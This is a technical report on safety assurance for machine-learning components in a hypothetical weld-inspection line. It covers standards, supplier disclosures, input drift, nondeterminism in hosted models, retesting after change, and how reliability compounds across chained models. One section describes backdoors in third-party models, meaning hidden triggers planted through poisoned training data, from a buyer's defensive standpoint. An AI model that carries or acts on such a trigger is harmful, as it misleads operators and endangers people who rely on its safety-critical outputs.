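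Another limitation is that AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say that they are not primarily concerned with large language models. It therefore suits the defect finder and the grader much better than the language model that drafts the repair recommendations. For systems that use such a model, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, propose three connected arguments about the general-purpose model, its adaptation to a particular purpose and the system around it. The argument about the general-purpose model is the hardest for a buyer to write.

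### Routes for existing components

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 offers three routes for accepting software that already exists. The first requires the supplier to have followed the standard from the start, which is hardly possible for a model that nobody can fully specify. Otherwise, the buyer can show that the software is *proven in use* or carry out an *assessment of non-compliant development*. On every route, the buyer also needs a safety manual that describes the software and the conditions for using it.

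To count as proven in use, a component must have a clearly limited function and a documented record of service. The record must cover one specific configuration, used under conditions close to those of the new application, and someone must have been able to notice dangerous failures. A frozen weld detector could meet most of these requirements, but noticing its dangerous failures would be difficult.

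Suppose the supplier reports that identical copies have inspected two million welds in other factories, and that customers have complained of three missed defects. If 1 in 200 of those welds needed repair, the copies faced 10,000 demands. If the customers had noticed every miss, the record would support a PFD below about 1 in 1,290 at 95% confidence. But they could find a miss only by examining a weld that the detector had passed. If they X-rayed a random 5% of those welds and found three misses, the record supports only a PFD below about 1 in 64 at the same confidence. If nobody knows how many they X-rayed, the record can't be used to estimate the PFD.

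This route fails much earlier for a general language model, because the model's function has no clear limits, its supplier may replace it every few months, and customers use it in too many different ways for anyone to count the failures.

The assessment of non-compliant development is for software that works but whose developers didn't follow the standard. The buyer documents what the software has to do in the new application and then shows, among other things, that:

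- the design documents are precise enough to demonstrate that the software does it;
- someone has systematically tested and reviewed all parts of the design and code;
- functions that the application doesn't need cannot do any harm;
- someone has identified the credible ways in which the software can fail and dealt with them.

An assessor could apply all this to the ordinary program that loads the photograph and carries out the model's arithmetic, but not to the weights, because nobody can review them the way they review code. The language model has no realistic chance of meeting the requirement about unneeded functions, since nearly everything it can do is unneeded.

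Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, a supplier can develop a *safety element out of context*, a part designed before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into. The supplier writes down its assumptions about how carmakers will use the part and develops the part to fit those assumptions. Each carmaker then has to check that the assumptions hold in its vehicle.

McDermid and colleagues have found it difficult to assess even hardware without knowing how it will be used. One of them advised on an electric motor that might drive a single wheel, the whole rear axle, or the rear axle of a car with two more motors at the front. Analysing every possible arrangement was more complicated than analysing a real car. McDermid and colleagues compare this to the general tests that AI developers run on language models before release, which also assume no particular use. A language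 model has far more possible uses than a motor.

For a narrow model, though, this arrangement suits the buyer best. The supplier of the weld detector could state that it assumes bare carbon steel, one type of joint, a certain range of brightness and at least 40 pixels per millimetre. A factory can check every item on that list. The list also shows which of the supplier's tests are relevant, though it doesn't prove that the detector works under those conditions.

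### Newer standards for AI

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers data in more detail. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through part of it. Developers must justify their choice of AI technology, trace each data requirement back to a safety requirement, and analyse the data for gaps that could cause dangerous errors. They must also assess the differences between the development computer and the one in the vehicle, and provide evidence that the system has no unintended functions.

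The requirements that Hawkins describes are the same no matter who trained the model. A carmaker that buys a model would therefore have trouble meeting them without the supplier's data analysis.

In Hawkins's example, the developers start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck. They reason that trucks and cars drive on similar roads, so reusing the weights should speed up training without compromising safety. They then train the network further on images of German road signs, after removing signs that don't exist in Britain. The similarity is a good reason to expect faster training, but it is weak evidence about what else the network learned from the truck's images. Only the truck's developers could document that, so the safety claim depends almost entirely on verifying the new model.

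A more general standard is being written. ISO/IEC (2024) published a technical report, TR 5469, on functional safety and AI. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to ISO/IEC, the examples part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. At that point, buyers could not yet require suppliers to comply with the complete specification.

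### Base models, hidden triggers and fine-tuning

According to Adelard, most commercial uses of machine learning start from a base model and *fine-tune* it, or train it further on data from the application. Adelard accepts this where the better performance outweighs the risks, particularly in less hazardous applications, provided the buyer can learn enough about the training data and the intended conditions of use to show that the data are relevant to the application.

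The invented factory could meet this condition for a defect finder that began as a general image model with published training data. It probably can't for its language model, because it doesn't know what data the base model was trained on. The factory could give the language model less responsibility by having an ordinary program take the decision to repair directly from the grader and print it at the top of the page. The language model would then draft only the explanation below.

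Adelard also warns that a model of unknown origin may contain backdoors, hidden triggers that make it misbehave in particular circumstances. Some arise by accident. For example, if inspectors had chalked a tick on the sound welds in the training photographs, the detector might have learned to pass any weld with a tick. Random testing deals with accidental triggers reasonably well, because the ones it is likely to miss are too rare to add much to the PFD. If a tick appears on only 1 in 100,000 bad welds, a test of 2,995 bad welds has a 97% chance of including no weld with a tick, but the trigger adds at most 0.00001 to the PFD.

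A deliberate trigger is different because the person who planted it can choose when to use it, so no sample of ordinary welds can show how often that will happen. *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development* (St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues) points out that manipulating a small amount of training data can change a model's behaviour considerably, and that the datasets are too large for people to inspect in full. The factory can only protect itself in other ways, such as by buying from a supplier it can hold responsible and controlling who can alter the photographs.

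Bias can pass from a base model to models built from it too. St John Lynch and colleagues mention that a medical model could learn from general text the false claim that an alkaline diet cures cancer. Developers can adapt some language models by adding a single new layer at the end, so most of what the model learned earlier may remain. The language model in the invented line might have been trained on thousands of web pages about hobby welding, where people treat small pores as a cosmetic problem.

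Like any retraining, fine-tuning makes the supplier's earlier test results out of date, and the model may lose abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. To be cautious, the factory should retest the fine-tuned model for any strength the supplier showed in the base model, such as rarely misreading a measurement. It should assume that any weakness the supplier reported, such as confusing millimetres with inches, remains until its own tests show otherwise.

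Medical device makers classify bought-in programs whose development they can't check as "software of unknown provenance". St John Lynch and colleagues consider the usual controls for such software inadequate for base models. In 2024 China issued a standard on pre-trained models in medical devices, but they found no equivalent in Europe or the United States. When a supplier withholds information, they place the burden on the device maker and say it should plan its tests around the worst case.

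### What suppliers provide

A buyer would most like to have a *component safety case*, a safety case for the model that the buyer can build into the case for the whole system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, found that the developers of the most capable general models don't supply one.

The researchers considered a fictional robot maker that wanted to use Google's Gemini 2.5 to write product code. The closest available case was Google DeepMind's, about the risk that a model might secretly pursue its own aims. It covered only use inside Google, and it concerned harm that reviewers put at over a billion dollars, whereas the robot maker wanted to keep its losses below 10 million. The finding rests on this one published case and the researchers' own knowledge of the field, not on a survey of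 developers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which disclosed their full methods for assessing risk. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers who build software on other people's models and surveyed 86. Most were well aware of the risks, but their checks when choosing a model were often inadequate, and poor documentation made checking harder.

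Barrett and colleagues want suppliers to state the conditions under which their claims hold, describe the known ways the model fails, analyse its reliability, and say which version of the model each test result came from. Suppliers of other safety components already provide much of this, for example in the safety manuals that IEC 61508 requires.

The EU's AI Act requires less. Under Article 53, the supplier of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. An annex lists the minimum contents:

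- the tasks it is meant for and the uses that the supplier permits;
- its release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs;
- the technical requirements for building it into another system;
- where applicable, the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the supplier selected and prepared them.

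The supplier must also publish a summary of the training content. This applies to free and open-source models too, but they are exempt from the documentation unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The annex includes no failure rates or test results for particular uses, but it could help the factory meet Adelard's condition for its language model, depending on how much the supplier writes about the data.

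The weld detector isn't a general-purpose model, so Article 53 doesn't cover it. Article 25 requires the maker of a high-risk AI system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply with the Act. The duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply in late 2026, and an inspection line that isn't part of the vessels it inspects may not count as high-risk anyway. The factory will therefore have to get the information it needs by contract.

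### What the buyer of the weld detector should request

The factory should ask before it signs, while the supplier still wants the sale.

| Request | What the factory needs it for | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the weights and image-processing software, with a promise not to change them without consent | To link every test result to the model in use | Reject the detector, unless the factory can run and freeze its own copy |
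| Assumed conditions of use: steels, joints, coatings, camera, lighting | To see which of the supplier's tests apply | Use it only on the kinds of weld that the factory has tested itself |
| Origin of the training photographs: factories, cameras, dates, number of each defect | To show relevance and find gaps | Claim nothing about the training, and test only on welds made after delivery |
| How the inspectors labelled the photographs | To find errors that the detector may have learned | Assume that they worked by eye, and check the factory's own tests by X-ray |
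| Number of bad welds tested and missed, for each kind | To calculate a PFD for the factory's own mix | Ignore the accuracy figure and measure the PFD from scratch |
| Number of candidate models and the data used to choose between them | To recognise a flattering score | Ignore the internal test results |
| Name and version of any base model | To look up known faults, and to see whether the grader has the same origin | Assume that it does, and claim no independence between the two |
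| Failures reported by other customers, the number of welds inspected and how the customers checked them | To judge whether the detector is proven in use | Give no credit for past service |

If the supplier answers every question except those about training photographs and labels, the factory could still aim for a PFD below 1 in 100. It would run a pilot and X-ray every weld until it had found 299 bad ones, which takes about 60 days at five bad welds a day. If the detector missed none of them, the factory could make the claim at 95% confidence for that hall and that mix of welds. The safety case would state that nobody outside the supplier knows what the detector learned from. If the factory needed a PFD below 1 in 1,000, the same approach would take about 20 months, and it might be cheaper to find a supplier who answers the questions.

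## When earlier test evidence stops applying

In a hypothetical example, a factory uses X-rays to check its weld detector on 299 bad welds and finds no misses. It can then claim a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 1 in 100. That claim may stop being true even if the model's weights are frozen, because the welds, the camera, the software around the model or the computer that runs it may change.

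In the PFD formula, P(x) is the probability of an input and F(x) shows whether the system fails on it. Different changes affect different parts of the sum.

| Change | Part affected | Old evidence that may still count |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs drift | P(x) | Miss rates for each kind of weld |
| The prompt, settings, hardware or serving software changes | F(x), for a few inputs or many | Most of it, if a comparison shows that the output has hardly changed |
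| The supplier replaces a hosted model | F(x), possibly on an unknown date | The operational profile and the test cases, but not the results |
| Someone retrains or fine-tunes the model | F(x), for any input | The same |

Zhao adds that a new oracle can change the measured reliability even if the service stays the same. For example, stricter inspectors would find more misses by the same detector.

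### Drifting inputs

At site A, the invented detector had a PFD of 2.0% when 5% of the bad welds were coated. If that share rises to 8% and the share of clean images falls to match, the PFD becomes 2.6%, which is above the 2.5% upper limit the site calculated at acceptance. The site can work this out without new tests because the miss rate for each kind of weld has not changed. But if dust builds up on the lens, even the "clean" images become hazy, and the 0.5% miss rate for clean images no longer applies.

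OpenAI met a similar problem when it investigated complaints in October 2025 that its coding agent, Codex, had got worse. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that a growing share of sessions used compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance falls as the number of compactions in a session rises. Tibo doesn't say how large the loss was, but more use of compaction could give users worse results even if the model hasn't changed.

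Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) explain in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that drift is hard to notice because changes in images are difficult to detect automatically and the right answer is often unavailable during operation. They suggest watching for indirect signs. For example, a moisture sensor can warn that fog has taken a car's sign detector outside its tested conditions, and if the detector reports a 30 mph sign on a British motorway, the detection is probably false.

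A light meter beside the camera could do the same job in the weld hall. Picardi and colleagues also suggest counting how often a model reports each class of object, but these counts are harder to interpret in the factory. Reported cracks could fall because the welding has improved or because the detector has got worse, and only X-rays of welds that the line passed would show which.

### Same weights, different answers

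A hosted language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0. One reason is that computers round results as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 is 1,000 when added from left to right, because each 0.4 is rounded away. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1,001.

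Rounding causes variation only when the order of calculation changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which draws on work by He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, explains that servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The software may calculate in a different order when the batch size changes, so one customer's answer can depend on how busy the service is. If two possible next words are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference determines which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

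In work by Atil and colleagues, cited in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages between runs at a temperature of 0. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared two types of graphics processor, used two or four at a time, with three batch sizes. The probability of the model's most likely word generally varied more with four processors than with two, and less with larger batches. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), fixing the random number generator's seed does not guarantee identical answers, though more precise arithmetic makes them more stable.

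This variation does not invalidate a reliability claim if the tests ran under the same conditions as normal use. Tests run on a quiet server at night may not represent results on a busy afternoon. The invented factory can largely avoid the problem by running its models on its own computer, one weld at a time.

Faults in the serving system are more serious. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025. In one, Anthropic began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts on 5 August. A routine change in how it distributed traffic made this worse, and 16% of requests went to the wrong servers in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using its coding agent, Claude Code, had at least one message misrouted. Later messages from the same user tended to go to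 the same wrong server, so any customer's tests of the service at the time would not have been independent.

The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could remove the most probable next word from consideration, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

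Anthropic admits that its evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A customer's small check could easily have missed it too. Suppose that one in ten misrouted requests produced a wrong answer. At the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, that adds 0.08 percentage points to the failure probability, which is most of the 0.1% allowed by a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000. A check with 100 prompts would have only about an 8% chance of including one of those wrong answers.

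Changes to a product built on a model can have similar effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the agent repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
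- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of evaluations then included one with a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, so it matters which layer of a service a buyer has tested. A factory might make a change like the third one to its own prompt without much thought. Even a buyer who tested the change could miss the loss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 87%, at a one-sided 5% significance level, the buyer needs about 1,400 independent prompts for each version.

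Many changes are harmless, however. OpenAI's investigation of Codex found no single large cause for the complaints. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and Tibo reports that the company removed it. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Neither two extra line breaks in the requests nor two months of prompt changes affected performance. OpenAI had to run evaluations to learn this, because nobody could tell from the size of a change whether it mattered.

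### Hosted models that change without notice

Hosted models have a history of changing while in use. Zhao cites Chen and colleagues, who in 2023 found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT assessed only months apart. Customers can now often request a fixed version, but the software that serves it can still change.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes to hosted models, on 29 of the 189 endpoints tested (addresses at which a supplier offers a model). The researchers sent hourly requests to each endpoint for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to a single output token, a word or part of one. They asked two of the suppliers, Lambda and Nebius AI, about the suspected changes. Both replied that they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

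Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public. We would need to know how many of the 189 endpoints served such models to tell whether those endpoints change more often than others. Still, a buyer can't assume that a host runs a public model the same way every month. A change in probabilities also doesn't necessarily make the answers worse.

This kind of monitoring costs an estimated $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a method that uses benchmark questions. For services that don't reveal probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that searches for prompts to which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two outputs. With these prompts, a small change in the model noticeably shifts how often each output appears. The researchers demonstrated the method on 131 endpoints from 34 suppliers. Both methods save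 money by not checking whether the answers are right, so an alarm gives the buyer a reason to retest but doesn't show whether reliability has fallen.

Ordinary monitoring often misses failures. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classifies 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning they came to light only through audits, complaints or manual review. This is weak evidence about AI in general because the collection is small and its sources include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was conventional software.

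### Retraining and partial retesting

When engineers change conventional software, they use *impact analysis* to limit retesting. They trace which functions depend on the changed code and retest only those. If someone changes only the layout of a printed report, the earlier tests of a pressure calculation still apply. Engineers can't isolate the effects of retraining a model in this way, because the model processes every input with the changed weights. Picardi and colleagues accept that current practice therefore requires a complete new assessment.

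They propose *Transfer Assurance* to make the effort more proportionate to the change. It builds on AMLAS and starts before the model enters service. The developers review the assumptions in the safety case and create monitors for those that might stop being true. For example, if a speech recogniser learned only from adult voices, a monitor should detect other voices.

When a monitor raises an alarm, or the developers want to improve the model, people who understand the safety case must first assess how the change affects it and record their reasoning. They may decide to restrict the system's use and leave the model unchanged. If they retrain it, they choose a method that preserves as much of the safety case as possible. They might freeze most of the network's layers and train the rest on a mixture of old and new data.

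Picardi and colleagues suggest that the developers may then not have to repeat their assurance work on the old data or the frozen layers. The developers would still have to justify how they collected and labelled the new data, then update the safety case and its monitors.

The argument is convincing for the old data, because a label that inspectors correctly gave a photograph in 2025 is still correct after retraining. It is weaker for the frozen layers. They still produce the same intermediate numbers from a photograph, but the retrained layers may use those numbers differently, and the model could stop finding pores. Evidence about the frozen part therefore can't replace a test of the whole model. Picardi and colleagues say they do not yet have a strategy for partly assuring models that learn in stages. The proposal would also save little work for a buyer who never had the supplier's records.

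Retesting a retrained detector can be much faster than the first test, because the factory can run the new model on its stored photographs of bad welds in minutes. The photographs must still match the current mix of welds, and they must not have been used to train the new model or to choose between candidates. Suppose the factory tries ten retrained models, each with a PFD of exactly 1%, on the same 299 bad welds. Each has about a 5% chance of passing without a miss. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

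The old model's record could also give the assessor more initial confidence in the new one, which would reduce the number of tests needed under the conservative Bayesian method. The assessor would need evidence that this kind of retraining rarely makes a model less reliable, perhaps from several earlier rounds in which the retrained model passed fresh tests.

For medical devices, the FDA deals with the problem by agreeing on the tests with manufacturers in advance. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Congress gave these plans a basis in law in December 2022. The FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices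 in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

Such a plan doesn't require anyone to predict which abilities retraining will damage, but the agreed tests have to be good enough to reveal the damage. The plan also doesn't cover changes nobody foresaw. The invented factory could agree a similar plan with its detector's supplier. The supplier could update the detector at most twice a year, using only new photographs of the same kinds of weld, and each update would enter service only after passing a test on photographs the supplier has never seen.

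### A rule for the weld line

The factory first needs a record of exactly what it tested. Zhao's list for a language model service includes the weights, instructions, decoding settings (which control how the model chooses words), document search, filters, caching and routing. For the weld line, the factory should add the camera, lamps and cropping software. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, will show whether the weights have changed.

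| Change | What the factory should do |
|---|---|
| New weights, including a compressed copy | Full retest on stored photographs |
| New cropping software | Full retest on the stored originals |
| New instructions or settings for the language model | Full retest of its drafts on stored cases |
| New camera, lens or lamps | Full retest on new photographs |
| New computer or calculation software | Compare scores on a sample, with a full retest if they differ noticeably |
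| Different mix of familiar welds | Recalculate the PFD and test more of any kind that has become common |
| New alloy, joint or coating | Send these welds to human inspectors until the line has passed tests on them |
| New inspectors or X-ray procedure | Have them judge a sample of old cases again |

If the factory replaced the language model with a hosted one, it would also need to retest the drafts in full after any new version or unexplained change.

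Testing a new camera takes more work than testing new weights because the stored photographs no longer match the images the detector will receive. The factory could mount the new camera beside the old one and collect photographs from both for about 60 days, while the line keeps using the old one.

A new computer requires less retesting because the factory can compare the detector's scores before and after the change without knowing which welds are bad. Comparing scores on 100,000 old photographs would have a good chance of revealing a fault that affects only 1 in 10,000. If the scores barely change, only welds very close to the decision threshold can get a different result.

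If nothing in the table changes, normal operation can add to the original evidence. Suppose the factory X-rays a random fifth of the welds that the line passes. It will discover only about a fifth of any misses, so five bad welds in operation provide roughly as much evidence as one in the original test. At five bad welds a day, a year without a discovered miss adds the equivalent of about 365 test demands. Together with the original 299, these would support a claim that the miss rate is below about 1 in 220, at 95% confidence.

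Adding up the results this way can hide a recent deterioration, so the factory should also look at each month separately. If the PFD rose to 7%, the X-rays would have about an 88% chance of revealing at least one miss within a month. If it rose only to 2%, the chance would be about 45%, and the factory might need several months to notice.

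## Calculating the reliability of a chain from its parts

Suppose the engineers at the invented factory have tested the defect finder, the grader and the language model separately and found that each errs on 2% of the welds that need repair. They want to calculate the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of the whole line.

### The product rule and its bounds

In the simplest model, the line succeeds on a weld only if all three stages do. If their errors are independent, the line's probability of success is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.941, so its PFD is 5.9%. Longer chains are much less reliable. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a process with 99% reliable steps gets through 10 steps without an error 90.4% of the time, but through 100 steps only 36.6%.

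Models trained on similar data rarely err independently. The engineers can still bound the PFD if no later stage repairs an earlier error. Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be the events that the first, second and third stages err. The line then fails when at least one of these events occurs.

- **Lower bound.** The line fails every time E₁ occurs, so its PFD is at least P(E₁). The same is true of E₂ and E₃, so the PFD is at least the largest of the three probabilities.
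- **Upper bound.** Every failure of the line involves at least one of the three events. P(E₁) + P(E₂) + P(E₃) therefore counts every failure at least once, and the PFD can't be larger than this sum.

The PFD of the line is therefore between 2% and 6%. Each stage errs on 20 of every 1,000 bad welds. If all three stages err on the same 20, the line fails on 20 welds, and if no two stages err on the same weld, it fails on 60. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves these bounds for any number of stages. The range can be very wide. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, give the example of ten components that are each right 90% of the time, whose combined answer could be right anywhere from never to 90% of the time.

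The upper bound lets engineers set an error budget without assuming independence. To keep the line's PFD below 1%, they could allow each of its three stages a third of a percent. But to be 95% confident in all three limits at once, they would need 98.3% confidence in each, which takes 1,227 failure-free demands per stage, compared with 299 for testing the whole line directly. Separate tests still help engineers find which stage to improve. Guo (2026) argues in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* that diagnosing a chain of several stages requires at least as many independent measures as there are stages.

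### Testing the grader on what the detector delivers

Engineers are most likely to get the calculation wrong when they choose an error rate for the grader. They probably tested the grader on neatly cropped pictures of defects, but in use it receives whatever the detector cuts out.

Say the detector misses 2% of the bad welds, and crops 10% of the defects it does find badly, perhaps cutting off the end of a crack. The grader errs on 2% of good crops and 12% of bad ones. Leaving out the language model, 10,000 bad welds then turn out as follows:

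| What the detector does | Bad welds | Failures of the two-stage line |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the defect | 200 | 200 |
| Finds it and crops it well | 8,820 | 176 |
| Finds it and crops it badly | 980 | 118 |
| Total | 10,000 | 494 |

The PFD is 4.94%. Adding the two stand-alone scores, 2% each, gives a supposed worst case of only 4%.

The upper bound itself is correct, but 2% is not the grader's error rate in this line. On the crops it really receives, it errs 3% of the time (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12%). With that figure the product rule gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 4.94%, which is exactly right. In general,

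P(both right) = P(detector right) × P(grader right, given that the detector was right)

This is true whether or not the errors are independent. The engineers need independence only if they replace the second factor with the grader's score from a separate test.

In effect, the detector determines the grader's operational profile, so replacing the detector can change the grader's error rate. Suppose a new detector misses fewer bad welds, only 1%, but badly crops 30% of the welds it finds. The grader's error rate would rise to 5% and the PFD of the line to 5.95%.

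The same effect can mislead a buyer who compares downstream models. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical modules that write literature reviews from papers found by a search stage. Each module's score is the share of the required papers it receives, multiplied by 0.8 for module A and 0.5 for module B. If A's search finds 20% of the required papers and B's finds 40%, A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.20. If both received the same half of the papers, A would score 0.40 and B would score 0.25.

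### Masking, and defects that nobody can recover

A later stage *masks* an error when the final result is right despite it. Masking invalidates the lower bound but not the upper one. For example, if the engineers counted every bad crop as a detector error, the detector would err on 11.8% of bad welds, and the lower bound would imply a PFD of at least 11.8%. The true PFD is 4.94% because the grader gets 88% of the bad crops right.

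A chain in which each stage can only discard candidates tends to mask false alarms and accumulate misses. If the detector mistakes shadows for cracks on 50 out of 1,000 sound welds and the grader dismisses 45 of them, the factory makes only five unnecessary repairs. But if the detector misses a crack, it sends nothing to the grader, so even a perfect grader would leave the PFD at 2%.

A later stage can recover missed defects only if the earlier stage has not discarded the information needed to find them. If the grader examined the full photograph of every weld and caught half of the detector's misses, the PFD would fall from 4.94% to 3.94%. The grader would also examine many more sound welds and probably raise some false alarms of its own. However, Aksu shows that no series of checks on the same evidence can beat the best possible decision from that evidence. For example, a third model examining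 the same photograph won't help if glare has completely hidden a crack.

*Cognitive Cells* (2026), on groups of small language models, proposes adding a restoring stage every few steps, in which several checkers correct the partial result by majority vote. It argues that this can keep the error bounded in a chain of any length if the restoring stage errs less often than the steps it corrects. The bound also requires that later checkers can repair errors that earlier ones missed. If each of 1,000 restoring stages had a 0.1% chance of letting through a permanent error, the chain would fail 63% of the time.

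The product rule gives the same result whatever order the stages are in, so it doesn't support the conclusion *Cognitive Cells* draws from it, that early stages matter most. Early stages matter more when their poor output makes later stages perform worse, as the bad crops do.

### Amplification and feedback

So far, each stage has been either right or wrong. When stages pass on measurements, a small error can grow. Suppose the detector in the invented line misjudges a crack's length by up to 0.1 mm. The grader's severity score rises by 5 points per millimetre, so this error can shift the score by up to 0.5 points. The grader adds its own error of up to 0.2 points, so the score may be off by up to 0.7. The language model recommends 0.5 mm of grinding per point, with its own error of up to 0.05 mm, so the final depth may be wrong by up to 0.4 mm. Of that, 0.25 mm comes from the detector's original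 0.1 mm error.

Han and colleagues prove a general version of this calculation for the difference between two chains. If Dₖ is the difference after stage k, then

Dₖ ≤ eₖ + jₖ + Lₖ × Dₖ₋₁

Here eₖ is how much the two versions of stage k differ when they get the same input, and Lₖ is how much the stage magnifies a difference in its input. If no L exceeds 1, the differences add up but are not magnified. The term jₖ allows for sudden jumps. A rule that calls for repair above 3 mm applies to a 3.01 mm crack but not to a 2.99 mm one, so jₖ may have to be as large as the difference between repairing a weld and leaving it alone. The theorem is therefore more useful for grinding depths than for yes-or-no decisions.

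Feedback occurs when a chain's output influences its later input. If the grader can send a weld back to the detector for a second crop, the engineers can treat the process as a longer chain with a second detection and a second grading. They have to test the second attempt separately, since only the difficult welds get one.

Feedback from one weld to the next is harder to handle. Suppose the language model sees its earlier recommendations, and that it errs with probability a after a correct recommendation and b after a wrong one. Its long-run error rate r must satisfy r = a(1 − r) + br, which gives

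r = a / (1 − b + a)

With a = 2%, the long-run rate is 2.8% if b is 30% and 16.7% if b is 90%. A test that clears the memory before each weld would give 2% in both cases, so the test has to include the memory if the factory intends to use it.

### What shared training data does

The effect of shared training data depends on how the factory connects the models. If they run in series, both have to be right, so overlapping errors reduce the number of failures. If they check each other and the system fails only when both miss a defect, overlapping errors make failures more common.

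If two models each err with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both err with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). For p = 2%, assuming that correlation is the only thing that changes:

| Correlation | Series: at least one errs | Mutual check: both err |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.96% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 3.76% | 0.24% |
| 0.5 | 2.98% | 1.02% |
| 1 | 2.00% | 2.00% |

A correlation of only 0.1 makes the pair of checkers six times worse but improves the series slightly, because the welds that the detector finds are then easier than average for the grader. That small gain is a poor reason to train both models on the same photographs, because a gap in the photographs could raise both error rates. Sharing them could also stop the grader from masking the detector's mistakes. The grader acts as a checker when it dismisses false alarms, and it can't do that well if the same shadows fool both models.

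Aksu gives a rule for a checker that accepts or rejects another model's output. Accepting an output multiplies the odds that it is right by β/α, where β is the share of right outputs that the checker accepts and α is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. If 95% of the language model's drafts are right, the odds are 19 to 1. A checker that accepts 98% of right drafts and 10% of wrong ones raises the odds to 186 to 1, so 99.5% of the accepted drafts are right. But if the checker learned from the same repair reports as the language model and accepts 60% of its wrong drafts, only 96.9% of the accepted drafts are right. The factory has to measure α on mistakes that this language model makes, just as it has to test the grader on real crops.

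Adding more models to a vote doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors. In Aksu's analysis, a vote among 1,000 models whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 is only about as stable as a vote among ten independent ones. If some conditions make most of the models wrong together, adding voters won't correct those cases. In Guo's example, a chain of 12 reasoning steps with a 3% error rate per step has a 31% chance of a wrong result. Choosing the majority of three candidates at each step should reduce this to at most 3.2% if the candidates are independent. Guo reports 4.7% and attributes the gap to correlation between the candidates.

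Patel and colleagues make a more serious mistake about correlation. They report 3.4 errors per million from votes among up to 13 models that each err 5% of the time, and calculate that such a system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This is an algebra slip. Their formula for the error rate of the vote is

(1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρ × p

They give a correlation of 0.08 for models from different families, which makes the second term alone 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. By the same formula, 13 models would reach 3.4 errors per million only if the correlation were below about 0.00005.

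### The composition theorems of 2026

Several papers published in 2026 prove results about models connected in series. The results look alike but rest on quite different assumptions.

| Source | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Aksu | Chain error lies between the largest stage error and the sum | The chain is right exactly when every stage is |
| Patel and colleagues | Success probabilities multiply | Steps fail independently |
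| Shin and colleagues, general result | Chain error is at most the sum of the stage errors, plus the error from combining correct answers | Each stage's errors are counted on the inputs it really gets |
| Shin and colleagues, narrower result | Chain error lies between the largest stage error and the sum | Inputs are fixed in advance, correct parts always give a correct whole, and no masking |
| Guo, on reasoning steps | Error over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ | ε limits the error rate after every possible correct history |
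| Han and colleagues | Differences between two chains grow by at most the later stages' sensitivities | Each stage's sensitivity has a known limit, with an allowance for jumps |

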